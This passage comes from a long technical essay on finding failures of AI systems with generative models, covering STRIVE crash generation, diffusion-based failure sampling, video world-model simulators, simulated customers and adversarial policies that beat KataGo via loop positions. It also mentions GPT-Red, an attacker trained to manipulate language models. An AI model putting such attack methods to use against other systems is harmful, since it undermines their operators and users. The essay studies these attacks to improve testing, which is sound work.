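- The generator cannot produce the roads on which the car fails.

A cell may be empty because the agent does not fail there, because the search has not yet found the failure, or because the generator cannot produce it. Running the search for longer helps only with the second case. If the cell stays empty, the search cannot distinguish between the other two. Filled cells can also mislead, since the failure found may be one of several kinds, and the generator may be unable to produce the rest.

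### A check for empty cells

To tell the three explanations apart, the tester needs scenarios that didn't come from the generator. The inversion steps in the check below come from Bau and colleagues.

1. Find or build valid scenarios with the empty cell's features, for example from recordings or by hand in a simulator. If experts conclude that none can exist, the cell is empty for a good reason.
2. Run the system on them. If it passes every time, the cell may really contain no failures, though a small sample says little. With 300 independent passes, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1% for scenarios collected in the same way. If the system fails, the search missed something.
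3. Test the inversion method. Generate scenarios from known latent vectors and see whether the method can reproduce them without being told the vectors. If it can't, it is too weak to settle the question.
4. For each failing scenario $x$, look for the closest output, $\min_{z \in Z} d(G(z), x)$, where $d$ measures the difference between two scenarios and $Z$ contains only the latent vectors that the original search could use. Try many starting points, then run the system on the best match.

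If the match falls in the empty cell and the system fails on it again, the generator could produce the failure, and the search was too short or its score led it elsewhere. If the important content is missing from every match, the generator probably can't produce it. If the match looks right but the system passes, the generator probably leaves out some detail that triggers the failure, so more searching may not help.

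In an invented example using the barred sevens from earlier, a tester's grid has an empty cell for sevens with a crossing stroke. The tester collects 50 barred sevens from foreign mail, and the digit reader misreads eight. The inversion method reproduces 98 of 100 digits that the VAE generated itself, but it returns all eight misread sevens without the bar, so a longer search would almost certainly have found no barred sevens.

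The last two steps need adjusting for flow and diffusion models, which can in principle produce nearly any image. For these models, the tester should check whether the latent vector lies in the region the search explored. If the generator takes a prompt, it is simpler to ask for the missing content and count how often it appears. If it appears in none of 3,000 images, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate for that prompt is below 0.1%. A person has to check any reported successes, because an automatic checker that wrongly reports a success in 0.1% of images would report at least one in 3,000 about 95% of the time, even if none contained the content.

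A second generator can supply the outside scenarios for the first step. One from an unrelated family is preferable, because Bohacek and colleagues found that the blind spots of such models correlated only weakly. A second generator won't help with content that both training sets lack.

The check also depends on the tester noticing an empty cell. If a generator of street scenes never produces people, every cell in a grid sorted by traffic density and time of day can still be full, even though the system has never been tested with a pedestrian.

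## Realism when an agent acts over time

Most of the evidence so far concerns single images. A robot or a driverless car acts over time, so a scenario for it includes a sequence of events, such as the paths of all the other cars for eight seconds. Each moment can look ordinary even if the sequence as a whole is close to impossible.

Suppose a landing craft reads its position 200 times on the way down, with an independent random error each time. About 36% of single readings are off to the right by at least 0.35 standard deviations, so one such reading would not seem odd. But the average of all 200 is at least that far off to the right only about once in 2.7 million landings. A validator that checks one reading or one video frame at a time could accept such an unlikely sequence.

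The system under test changes the scenario by acting. If a car brakes earlier than it did in a recording, the recorded car behind it may drive through it. The tester therefore needs a simulator in which other road users react, but their reactions can be unrealistic even when the starting scene is real.

### Could a competent agent have avoided the failure?

A classifier's mistake counts only if the input's label is still correct. Driving rarely has one right action, so the equivalent test is whether the failure was avoidable, meaning that a competent agent in the same situation could have prevented it. For example, if three cars box in a fourth and ram it, the crash doesn't count as the fourth car's mistake.

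Whether a collision was avoidable depends on who counts as a competent driver and on when the scenario starts. In an invented example, a child runs out from behind a parked van, 10 metres ahead of a car. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 8.5 metres from 30 km/h. If the test starts with the child in the road and the car at 50 km/h, no driver could stop in time. If it starts five seconds earlier, a driver who knows that the child is there can slow down before reaching the van and avoid the collision. Whether a careful driver who doesn't know would also slow down depends on the street.

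When checking whether a failure was avoidable, the tester can use hindsight or limit the reference driver to what the car's sensors showed at each moment. Hindsight is much easier to program, but it will count some failures as avoidable even though no real driver would have avoided them.

### STRIVE

The clearest worked example is STRIVE, which Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021) describe in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*. STRIVE searches for traffic that leads a car's planner into a collision, then looks for a path that would have avoided it. The planner is the software that predicts how other vehicles will move and chooses the car's path.

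1. Train a traffic model. A VAE learns from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, to predict six seconds of traffic from the previous two seconds and a map. Each vehicle has its own latent vector of 32 numbers. The decoder turns these into accelerations and passes them through a simple physical model of a steered vehicle, so cars can't jump sideways.
2. Start from a real scene, and find the latent vectors that reproduce its traffic.
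3. Search for a crash. Adjust the latent vectors of all the other vehicles so that one of them gets closer to the planner's car. STRIVE can't compute gradients through the planner, so it takes them from the traffic model's imitation of the planner, and it runs the real planner again at every step.
4. Penalise unlikely motion, large departures from the original scene, collisions among the other vehicles and driving off the road.
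5. Look for a way out. Keep the other vehicles on their paths from the crash, and search for a plausible path on which the planner's car hits nothing. If the search fails, discard the scenario.

The penalty for unlikely motion is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \gamma_i \log p(z_i \mid X, M),$$

where $N$ is the number of other vehicles, $z_i$ is the latent vector of vehicle $i$, $X$ is the traffic of the previous two seconds and $M$ is the map. The weight $\gamma_i$ is close to 1 for most vehicles but close to 0 for the one about to hit the planner's car. Rempe and colleagues loosened the penalty in this way because the training data contain no collisions, so a strong penalty made it hard to produce any. In practice the weight falls from 1 to as little as 0.005.

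This weakens the case for realism where it matters most, in the car that causes the crash. The learned model keeps the surrounding traffic plausible but has little influence on that car. The car's realism depends mainly on the physical model, the real scene it started from and the penalty for leaving the road. Limiting the learned model's influence here is understandable, because a model of crash-free traffic would rate every crash as unlikely, including the ones that really happen.

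Rempe and colleagues tried STRIVE on two planners, one that replays the path a human drove in the recording and one that follows hand-written rules. The last column below is the product of the first two columns.

| Planner | Scenes in which the search caused a crash | Crashes with a way out | Scenes that gave an avoidable crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed human path | 43.7% | 82.4% | 36% |
| Rule-based planner | 27.4% | 86.8% | 24% |

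The rule-based planner crashed in only 1.2% of the same scenes before the search changed them. The percentages apply to fewer than 500 scenes, which the researchers picked from 1,200 as the most likely to give a useful crash. The replayed path never reacts to anything, so its crashes are evidence of what the search can do but not of a weakness in a planner.

To measure what the traffic model contributes, the STRIVE paper also tests a search without it, which changes the accelerations of a single chosen car and uses the same physical model. In scenes where both searches caused a crash of the replayed car, STRIVE's attackers accelerated about half as hard on average (0.98 against 2.00 m/s²). They left the drivable area less often, though still in 10.8% of cases, against 16.5% without the traffic model. STRIVE's crashes were also avoidable more often (83.5% against 73.4%). Its attackers were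 far more likely under the traffic model too, but its search penalizes low likelihood under that model, so the other differences are better evidence that the model helps.

#### What the avoidance check can miss

The check has the benefit of hindsight, because it optimises the whole escape path at once using every other car's future path. Those paths are fixed, so if the planner's car brakes to escape, the simulated car behind it keeps coming and hits it, although a real driver would probably brake too. The check may then discard an avoidable crash. It can also keep an unavoidable one, when the escape uses a gap that a real driver would have closed. A failed search doesn't prove that no escape exists, so a better optimiser might have found one for some of the crashes judged unavoidable.

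Whether a crash is avoidable also depends on what the agent can do. The rule-based planner can't change lanes. In most of the head-on crashes and crashes from behind, it still collided under every setting that Rempe and colleagues tried, although a car that could swerve might have escaped. If they had kept only the crashes this planner could avoid, they would have discarded those and missed its most serious flaw. Zhao and colleagues' rule for robot models has this drawback, because it gives a scene no credit if the robot fails all four runs.

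A crash that the planner could have avoided can still be another driver's fault. Crashes from behind were the type most often impossible to avoid, which the researchers attributed to negligent drivers following the car. They had already stopped the search from using cars behind the planner as attackers, but such crashes still occurred.

The generated crashes helped improve the planner. When the researchers tuned its settings on ordinary and generated scenes together, the collision rate in new generated scenes fell from 68.6% to 51.4%, but the rate in ordinary scenes rose from 4.6% to 6.0%. Adding a second group of settings, with a learned switch for when to use it, kept the rate in ordinary scenes at 4.6% and lowered the rate in generated ones to 54.3%.

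#### Later crash generators

Later crash generators often use diffusion models, and *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) describes several. SAFE-SIM guides a diffusion model so that one chosen vehicle drives aggressively, and lets the tester specify key features of the scene. DrivingGen learns from real recordings to generate dangerous driving. Wang and colleagues object that methods like DrivingGen need many recorded failures, which a new driving system doesn't have. STRIVE avoids that need by loosening its penalty, so the tester has to choose between collecting real crashes and relying on a model trained without any.

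### Failures in proportion to their probability

STRIVE can find a crash that is possible and has a way out, but it doesn't give the crash's probability. Another approach treats realism as a matter of degree. The tester first writes down a disturbance model, $p(x)$, which gives a probability density to every sequence $x$ of disturbances, such as gusts of wind, sensor errors or sudden movements by a pedestrian. The aim is then to sample failures from

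$$p^*(x) \propto \mathbf{1}\{\rho(f(x)) \le r\}\; p(x).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the simulated run under those disturbances, $\rho$ measures how far the run stays from failure, and the run fails if $\rho$ is at most $r$. If one failure is twice as likely as another under $p$, it should turn up twice as often in the sample, so very unlikely failures can still appear but take up little of the tester's time.

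The samples indicate which failures are most common among failures. They don't give the overall failure rate, which the tester has to estimate separately.

#### Learning the failures with a diffusion model

*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) trains a diffusion model to draw such samples. The method, DiFS, starts with random disturbances from $p$, runs the simulator on each, and trains the model to generate disturbances for a requested distance from failure. It then requests disturbances closer to failure than most of those it has seen, simulates them to measure how close they came, and retrains the model on the closest. It repeats these steps until enough of the new samples cause failures.

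The realism comes entirely from the disturbance model, since the process uses no photographs or driving logs. The diffusion model learns where the failures are.

Delecki and colleagues tested DiFS on five problems. The largest involved 1,200 numbers (six noisy measurements at each of 200 moments while a fighter aircraft's autopilot tries to avoid the ground). For comparison, they also collected 1,000 failures on each problem by plain random sampling. A simulated lunar lander failed in only about one landing in 1.8 million, so collecting its failures took two billion landings, or about 520 days of computing on one processor core. DiFS used 100,000 landings, after which 67% of the disturbances it generated caused a failure.

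An older method that searches for the single most likely failure did even better by that measure, at 91%. But only 3% of the 1,000 known failures had one of its samples close by, compared with 88% for DiFS. A tester who counted only the failures would have preferred the older method and seen almost none of their variety. (A later section explains this measure, called coverage.)

The match with random sampling matters because the algorithm does not guarantee it. Once DiFS starts training on its own samples, no step corrects them if they drift from the proportions that $p$ implies. The researchers could check for drift because they were able to run the two billion landings. With a slower simulator or a rarer failure, a tester would have to trust the method without that check.

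#### The 2025 driving study

DiFS assumes that every run starts from the same situation. Wang and colleagues dropped this assumption for a car crossing a four-way junction while one other car approaches. They trained a separate diffusion model for each direction the other car could come from. Each model takes the starting positions and speeds and generates 23 successive errors in the first car's sensor readings of the other. They also collected over 1,000 collisions per direction by random sampling, which took three weeks on a computer cluster.

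| Other car comes from | Collisions per million random runs | Collisions among the diffusion model's runs | Improvement over random runs | Coverage of known collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.45 | 21.3% | about 147,000 times | 80% |
| North | 757 | 0.5% | about 6 times | 90% |
| West | 21.7 | 0.9% | about 430 times | 43% |
| East | 92.5 | 1.6% | about 170 times | 78% |

The gain is very large from the south, the same road the tested car comes from, where random sampling found 1,028 collisions in 707 million runs. From the north, the gain is only sixfold after 90 hours of training. From the west, more than half of the known collisions had no close match among the generated ones. The cross-entropy method, an older technique that fits a bell-shaped distribution to the failures, found no collisions from the south and had lower coverage in all three directions where it did find some.

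The random runs and the diffusion model use the same sensor errors, so comparing them can't show whether those errors are realistic. The researchers set the errors "to ensure a reasonable failure rate", not from measurements of a real sensor. The errors have a variance of 1/0.15, or a standard deviation of about 2.6. A lane is 0.04 wide in the simulator's units, so if the errors use the same units, a typical error is about 65 lane widths. The researchers may have meant a different scale, but without knowing it, a reader can't tell whether the collisions come from a slightly noisy sensor or a broken one.

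Here too, the agent may be unable to avoid a failure. If a sensor places the other car far from where it is, no planner that relies on that sensor alone could prevent the crash. The crash is then a reason to add a second sensor, not evidence of a fault in the planner.

#### How much depends on the disturbance model

Small differences in how the tester chooses $p$ can greatly change the results. For example, if a failure requires an error of at least five standard deviations in one direction, doubling the variance makes it about 700 times as likely.

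Such choices are easy to get wrong. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) samples failures of a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The researchers say their values reflect that the pedestrian is less likely to accelerate lengthways than sideways, yet they give lengthways acceleration ten times the variance of sideways acceleration. This may only be a wording error. If it isn't, the sampler accurately produces failures for a pedestrian who moves differently from the one the researchers intended.

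The assumption that errors are independent matters at least as much. The failures DiFS found for the lunar lander seem to come from a roughly constant error in the reported position and orientation, which makes the craft drift off course. Independent errors almost never stay roughly constant, as with the 200 readings at the start of this section, so the disturbance model assigns this failure a very low probability. But a badly calibrated sensor could cause it on every flight.

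The failures that the search misses therefore now depend on the disturbance model rather than the generator. In the junction study, $p$ covers only sensor errors, with one other car and no pedestrians, so more sampling will never produce a scenario with a cyclist. A disturbance model fitted to ordinary conditions would also assign too little probability to the unusual situations that adversaries look for on purpose. The advantage of a disturbance model over a neural network is that its assumptions are written down, so an engineer can compare them with sensor logs and correct them.

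### Video models as simulators

STRIVE and the junction study test planners that receive positions and speeds. Many newer robot and driving systems work directly from camera images, so a simulator for them has to produce the images their cameras would record after every action. Developers now train video models to do this.

#### What broad pretraining adds

Waymo's world model, announced in February 2026, generates camera images and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. It is built on Genie 3, a broadly trained video model, which was trained further to produce the lidar output of Waymo's own hardware. Ordinary video can teach the model what an elephant looks like and how it walks, but it contains no lidar readings, and Waymo's fleet has probably never recorded an elephant. The model therefore has to infer an elephant's lidar readings by combining what it learned from video with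 the fleet's lidar recordings of other things.

That guess may be good for a large solid animal. It is riskier for several other scenes Waymo shows, including a flooded street, heavy snow and a fire, because water, snowflakes and smoke reflect or scatter laser light in ways that ordinary video doesn't record. Waymo's cars record camera and lidar data at the same time, so the company could test the model by giving it only the camera footage of a real snowstorm and comparing the generated lidar with the real readings. The announcement reports no such comparison.

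Engineers can also take a recorded drive and have the car follow a different route through it. Waymo's example is testing whether its car could safely have driven more confidently instead of yielding. The same tool could check whether a crash was avoidable, and do so better than STRIVE if the other road users respond to the new route as real people would. Another feature converts dashcam footage into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have detected, so engineers can start from a real rare event even if no Waymo car was there.

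According to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026), Waymo uses these worlds to train its driving software. Waymo's own announcement presents them as a tougher safety benchmark. If the company uses one simulator for both, the software could learn to handle simulated elephants and then pass a test whose elephants have the same errors.

#### Evidence from real robots

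The best evidence that simulated failures match reality comes from robot arms. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, adapted Google DeepMind's video model Veo 2 to simulate a two-armed robot. The simulator takes the robot's next planned movements and the current view from four cameras, and generates what the cameras would see. The robot's control program, or policy, reacts to those images, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. People then watch the video and judge whether the robot succeeded.

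The researchers compared these verdicts with more than 1,600 trials on real robots. On familiar tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction, the simulator ranked eight policies accurately. Its predicted success rates rose and fell with the real ones but were too low throughout.

This error is tolerable when choosing between policies, but worse when looking for failures. If a policy succeeds in 80% of scenes in reality and the simulator predicts 60%, at least half of the simulated failures would not happen on the real robot. The published measures also compare averages over many scenes. A simulator could get the average right even if the policy fails in different scenes in simulation than in reality, and a tester who wants to fix a particular failure needs to know whether that one is real.

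Choromanski and colleagues created unfamiliar scenes by using an image editor to change the first frame. They added a coloured cloth as a new background, a small or large soft toy, or an object the robot had never handled, and then rebuilt each scene with real props. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the soft toys would reduce success the least, the cloth more and the new object the most. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, but if it rests only on these four kinds of change, unrelated numbers would correlate at least that well about 7% of the time. The videos also suggested that many of the failures happened because the robot reached for a more familiar object. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, for example, it reached for a banana.

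They also searched for dangerous behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model, picked out scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous instruction, so that the danger depended on how the robot carried out the instruction. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and shut a laptop on scissors lying on the keyboard when told to close it. When the researchers set up these scenes with real props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways. The robot could presumably have avoided both failures by waiting for the hand to move away and by moving the scissors first.

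These reproductions are stronger evidence than anything in Waymo's announcement, but they cover only failures that the simulator had predicted. The study doesn't report how many predicted failures didn't happen on the real robot. Finding the failures that the simulator misses would also require rebuilding scenes that went well in simulation and checking whether the real robot fails in any of them.

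The soft toys and scissors also suggest what broad pretraining adds. They were unfamiliar to the policies or rare in the robot's own recordings, but they are common in ordinary images and video, so a broadly trained model has a good chance of drawing them properly. Pretraining plausibly made the difference, although the study includes no simulator trained only on robot data for comparison. Pretraining may help less with a tornado crossing a road, which is rare in video too. Kang et al. found that video models tend to copy the closest example in their training data.

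The model still has trouble simulating contact between objects, even familiar ones. In one generated video, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. Each frame looks realistic, so someone would notice the error only by watching the sequence. Eight-second episodes also miss failures that build up slowly, and the researchers list consistent simulations of a minute or more as an unsolved problem.

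### Simulated users

Customer-service agents also act over time, and testers often have a language model play the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such models with 451 real people on the same 165 airline and shopping tasks. On a scale from 0 to 100 for resemblance to real users, the best model scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. The simulated customers gave all their details at once and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with real people. Simulation can also understate an agent's success rate. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) sorted shopping tasks by how often an agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer, then gave the tasks to people in the United States. On tasks where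 the agent had failed every time, it succeeded with 30.8% of the real customers. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with only 39.0%. Chance may explain part of the first gap, because a task with a true success rate of 20% will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, but it is a less likely explanation for the second. The agent's success rates with simulated and real customers differed by an average of 20.3 percentage points for speakers of African American Vernacular English, against 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English.

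## When do failures outside the training distribution matter?

A tester can accept that a generator leaves out valid scenarios and still defend the restricted search, on the grounds that the missing scenarios hardly matter:

- Tests should reflect use, because a system needs to work in the situations it will meet.
- Use resembles the training data, which came from the same streets, kitchens or envelopes.
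- So failures in scenarios unlike the data will seldom happen, and a search that skips them loses little.

### The case for representative tests

*Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) supports the first premise. It argues that a standard of correctness for a neural network makes sense only in the context where people use the network. It therefore tests networks on data from that context and tries to reduce the number of examples people must label.

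Limited budgets make the argument stronger. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* that methods which look for any misclassification are likely to waste effort on inputs that are unrealistic or very rare in use. They propose looking for "operational" adversarial examples, which are failures that are relatively likely to occur in use.

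Suppose an unrestricted search returns 10,000 failures, of which 20 are likely to occur in use and nearly all the rest are noise. At five minutes each, one person would need over 800 hours to look at them all. If the developers have time to fix 50 and pick them at random, they will most likely fix none of the 20. A restricted search that returns 100 failures, including 10 of the 20, is far more useful to them, even though it misses the other 10. Repairs can also have side effects. When STRIVE first tuned its planner on generated crashes, the planner collided more often in ordinary traffic.

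This is a good argument, but it supports relying on the training data more than relying on the generator. The GAN that generated churches without people had photographs of people in its training set, so even a tester who accepts both premises has no reason to accept that omission.

### Stable use: rare but severe failures

Assume that tomorrow's situations come from the same distribution as the data. The expected harm from one use of the system is

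$$H = \sum_x p(x)\, q(x)\, h(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of scenario $x$, $q(x)$ is the probability that the system fails in it, and $h(x)$ is the harm if it does. The defence shows that $p$ is small outside the data. It needs $h$ to be moderate there too.

Here is an invented example with a delivery robot:

| Failure | Frequency | Harm each time | Expected harm per million deliveries |
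|---|---|---|---|
| Scuffs a parcel | 1 in 100 deliveries | €10 | €100,000 |
| Drives into a person lying on the pavement | 1 in 1,000,000 deliveries | €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 |

The second failure is 10,000 times rarer than the first and contributes ten times as much expected harm. Yet if the developers train a generator on 100,000 recorded deliveries, there is a 90% chance that the recordings show no one lying on the pavement.

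A weakness of weighting failures by harm is that anyone can imagine a catastrophe and assign it a large harm value. A tester can't investigate them all, and the data can't be used to estimate how often an event happens if they don't include it. But a rough estimate of the frequency is often enough. In the example, the collision outweighs the scuffed parcels if it happens more than once in ten million deliveries, and a tester might be able to determine whether it does from ambulance records.

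Rare situations can also add up. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of unusual situation, each with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in a given delivery. Together they make up 1% of deliveries, but about 90% of the kinds will be missing from the 100,000 recordings. A tester who dismisses each missing kind as too rare to matter will ignore nearly 1% of deliveries.

When use is stable, the defence works well for mild failures, but it works for severe ones only if someone has checked that they are rare enough.

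### Changing conditions

The second premise is about past conditions, which can change. Suppose the robot's home city has snow on 0.1% of deliveries, and the robot fails on 5% of deliveries in snow and 0.1% of the others. Its overall failure rate is about 0.105%, and snow accounts for about 5% of the failures. The company then expands to a city with snow on 20% of deliveries. The robot's failure rate there is 1.08%, and snow accounts for 93% of the failures.

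If the tester knows how the conditions will change, one remedy is to reweight the old results by the ratio

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}.$$

Each snowy delivery then counts 200 times. But 10,000 test deliveries in the old city include only about 10 in snow, and there is a 60% chance that the robot completes all of them. In that case, the reweighted failure rate would be about 0.08%, less than a tenth of the true figure. If the old data contain no snow at all, reweighting cannot correct the estimate. The tester could generate the missing weather, as the power-equipment company did, but only about half of that company's images were valid.

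A better remedy, used in operational testing, is to collect new data whenever the context changes. If correctness depends on context, old test results may no longer hold after such a change. But data from a new city are available only once someone is driving a robot there. A supervised trial can help with snow, but not with a change that nobody expects.

### An opponent who looks for failures

An adversary chooses a situation because the system fails in it, so how often that situation arose in past use is a poor guide to how often it will occur. The clearest evidence comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of stones by filling all of its liberties, the empty points next to it.

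KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program, and its training data are mainly games it played against itself. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026, but only with a two-stone head start. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* quotes him as saying before the match that it was "currently impossible" to beat AI in an even game.

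Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program to beat KataGo. The attacker started from random play and faced fixed copies of KataGo, moving to stronger versions as it improved. It could query KataGo's network but couldn't see the weights, and it learned only from its own moves. The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule and repeated the training. Training the second attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

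The adversary won by getting KataGo to build a large group of stones that loops back on itself, then surrounding and capturing the loop. Until shortly before the capture, KataGo typically predicted with over 99% confidence that it would win.

- When KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is already well above human strength, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games.
- When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the attacker won 72% of 50 games.
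- The attacker lost to human amateurs, so it wasn't winning by playing Go well.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records. He won 14 of 15 games without computer help against the strongest KataGo-based bot then on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that a human professional would almost never lose with. Other people have since used the trick against KataGo and four other Go programs.

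#### How rare the positions are

Wang and colleagues describe such loops as "very uncommon in normal play". David Wu, who created KataGo, estimates that large loops whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. He knows of a notable case in top professional play only every few years.

Wu also has a theory of why KataGo misjudges groups that form a loop. Each layer of its network passes information only between neighbouring points, so it may have learned to count a group's liberties by adding up counts passed along the chain of stones. This works if the chain has ends, but in a loop the counts can go round repeatedly, so the network counts the same liberties several times. A correct method is harder to learn and rarely helps on the training data. Wu is over 70% confident in the general idea. As evidence, he points out that KataGo's error disappears when he edits a position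 to break the loop and leaves the rest of the fight intact.

Even if KataGo lost every ordinary game that contained such a loop, it would lose fewer than one game in 1,000 this way, by Wu's estimate. A tester who ranked failures by how often they occur in use would have put this one near the bottom, yet an opponent aiming for it won 973 games out of 1,000.

This doesn't make every strange scenario important, because the adversary must be able to bring it about. Wang and colleagues also built a board position by hand in which Black has a simple winning strategy, but KataGo, playing both sides, loses as Black 40% of the time. The position looks unlike any from a real game, and an opponent may have no way to reach it. The adversary also needs a motive. Someone might well disguise a stop sign to cause a crash, but few people would gain from getting a postcode misread.

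The problem also occurs outside games. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker that was trained to manipulate language models and found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series.

#### Adding the failures to the data

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with loops, beginning in December 2022. The original attacker soon stopped winning against versions that searched even a little. But after further training, the attacker used a slightly different loop to win 47% of 400 games against the new KataGo, which searched 4,096 positions per move.

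Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three kinds of defence and trained new attackers against each.

| Defence | Positions searched per move | Games won by an attacker trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from known loop positions, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same with newer attacks added, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine alternating rounds of training attacker and defender | 65,536 | 42% |
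| A vision transformer instead of KataGo's usual network | 65,536 | 78% |

Each of these attackers still used a loop but changed its size or surroundings. People find the variants about equally easy to handle, but the networks didn't generalise well from one to the next. Another attacker found a new weakness in the December 2023 version. KataGo would give away two stones and then be unable to recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. This attacker won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but did worse when it searched more deeply.

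The defences did make attacks harder. One attacker trained from an early starting point beat the nine-round defender in 81% of games at 512 positions per move, but in only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, and they suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work. A tester who adds one discovered failure to the training data of the generator or the system may therefore cover very little of the region around it.

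### Would a generator trained on ordinary games have found the loops?

Neither Go paper tested this, so the answer is an inference. A large generator of board positions could probably produce a loop occasionally, but searching it would probably not have exposed the weakness.

Examples would be scarce, because by Wu's estimate fewer than 100 in 100,000 ordinary games contain a suitable loop. A generator can also get every small patch of the board right and still fail to close a chain of stones into a loop, since that depends on stones far apart, much as the Mario generator drew broken pipes. A filter that kept only likely positions would then remove most of the loops the generator did produce.

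The search would also need a way to detect KataGo's mistakes. The natural way is to check its moves with a stronger program, such as KataGo with more time to search. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost to the attacker and let it search a billion positions from each. It still chose a losing move every time, so a search that relied on this check would have recorded no failure.

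Someone who found the error might still have set it aside. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, KataGo's developer recalls seeing two other Go programs struggle with such groups a couple of years before the attack. According to Wang and colleagues, nobody knew that an opponent could exploit the weakness consistently. Showing this took a search that rewarded winning and did not penalize strange play.

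However, training an attacker takes a lot of computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) contrasts this approach with MADRID, which needs no training and uses quality-diversity search to look for settings in which an agent plays badly. Such a search might find the loops sooner if the tester let it vary the board freely, but it would still need a reliable way to judge whether the agent had played badly.

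### Do the generator and the system fail in the same places?

The defence also assumes that the system is about as reliable outside the generator's range as inside it. If the two learned from the same data, both may be weak wherever examples were scarce. Let $m$ be the share of use that lies outside the range, and let $e_{\text{in}}$ and $e_{\text{out}}$ be the system's failure rates inside and outside it. The share of failures that the search can't reach is

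$$\frac{m\, e_{\text{out}}}{m\, e_{\text{out}} + (1-m)\, e_{\text{in}}}.$$

With $m = 2\%$ and a failure rate of 1% everywhere, the search misses 2% of failures. If the failure rate outside the generator's range rises to 30%, the search misses 38% of failures, even though the generator covers the same share of use. A validator trained on the same data can have the same gap.

Go provides some evidence that different systems make the same errors. Wu tried loop positions on Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, which other teams had trained, and all three misjudged them badly. The attacker trained against KataGo also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF without any adjustment, although it lost to amateurs. The cause isn't just a shared network design, since Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer has the same weakness. They suspect self-play training, which may leave the same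 situations unexplored in every program. But all these programs are Go players, so the evidence doesn't show whether an agent and a generative model would share errors too.

Image generators have trouble with rare things. *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models* (2023) finds that they can fail even on concepts with several thousand training images. It suggests that common concepts dominate what the network learns, the same explanation given for classifiers that do badly on rare classes. *Do I look like a `cat.n.01` to you?* (2025) finds that generators asked for a very specific kind of thing tend to draw the broader kind, without the features that distinguish the specific one. A classifier that has learned the broader kind in the same way would probably miss those features too, but the paper's benchmark didn't test classifiers.

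Other results suggest that the overlap is only partial. *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance* (2023) tested prompts that relate two things by a verb. The model correctly drew some relations that appeared at most ten times in its training data, and failed on others that were common. Rarity in the training data therefore only partly predicts what a generator can't draw. Bohacek and colleagues found that unrelated generators had rather different blind spots, and a generator and a classifier differ even more in what their training rewards.

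The rare-concepts paper also found that diffusion models could draw rare concepts that ordinary sampling seldom produced, if the researchers chose the starting noise carefully with the help of a few reference images. The resulting images improved classifiers that had only a few real examples to learn from, so the generator could supply something the classifiers lacked. However, the generator had learned from a much larger collection of images, and the worry that both networks will make the same errors is greatest when they learn from the same images.

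None of these image studies compared a generator's omissions with a classifier's errors on the same rare things. To test the link directly, a researcher could train both on one dataset and choose, say, 200 classes of varying rarity. For each class, the researcher would record how often people recognise the generated images and how often the classifier mislabels real photographs kept out of the training data. The researcher should then compare classes that are equally common in the data, since rarity alone could otherwise explain any correlation between the two rates. If the classifier still does worst on the classes the generator draws worst, counting rare examples in the data will not be enough to find the failures the search misses.

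## Measuring what the generator leaves out and bounding the risk

A tester who searches inside a generator needs to measure how much the generator leaves out. Even an exhaustive search needs this measure, because a proof about everything the generator can produce is easily mistaken for a proof about the real system. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) produced a proof about everything their generator could produce for a taxiing aircraft, and also measured how well the generator covered its training images.

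### A proof for every image the generator can produce

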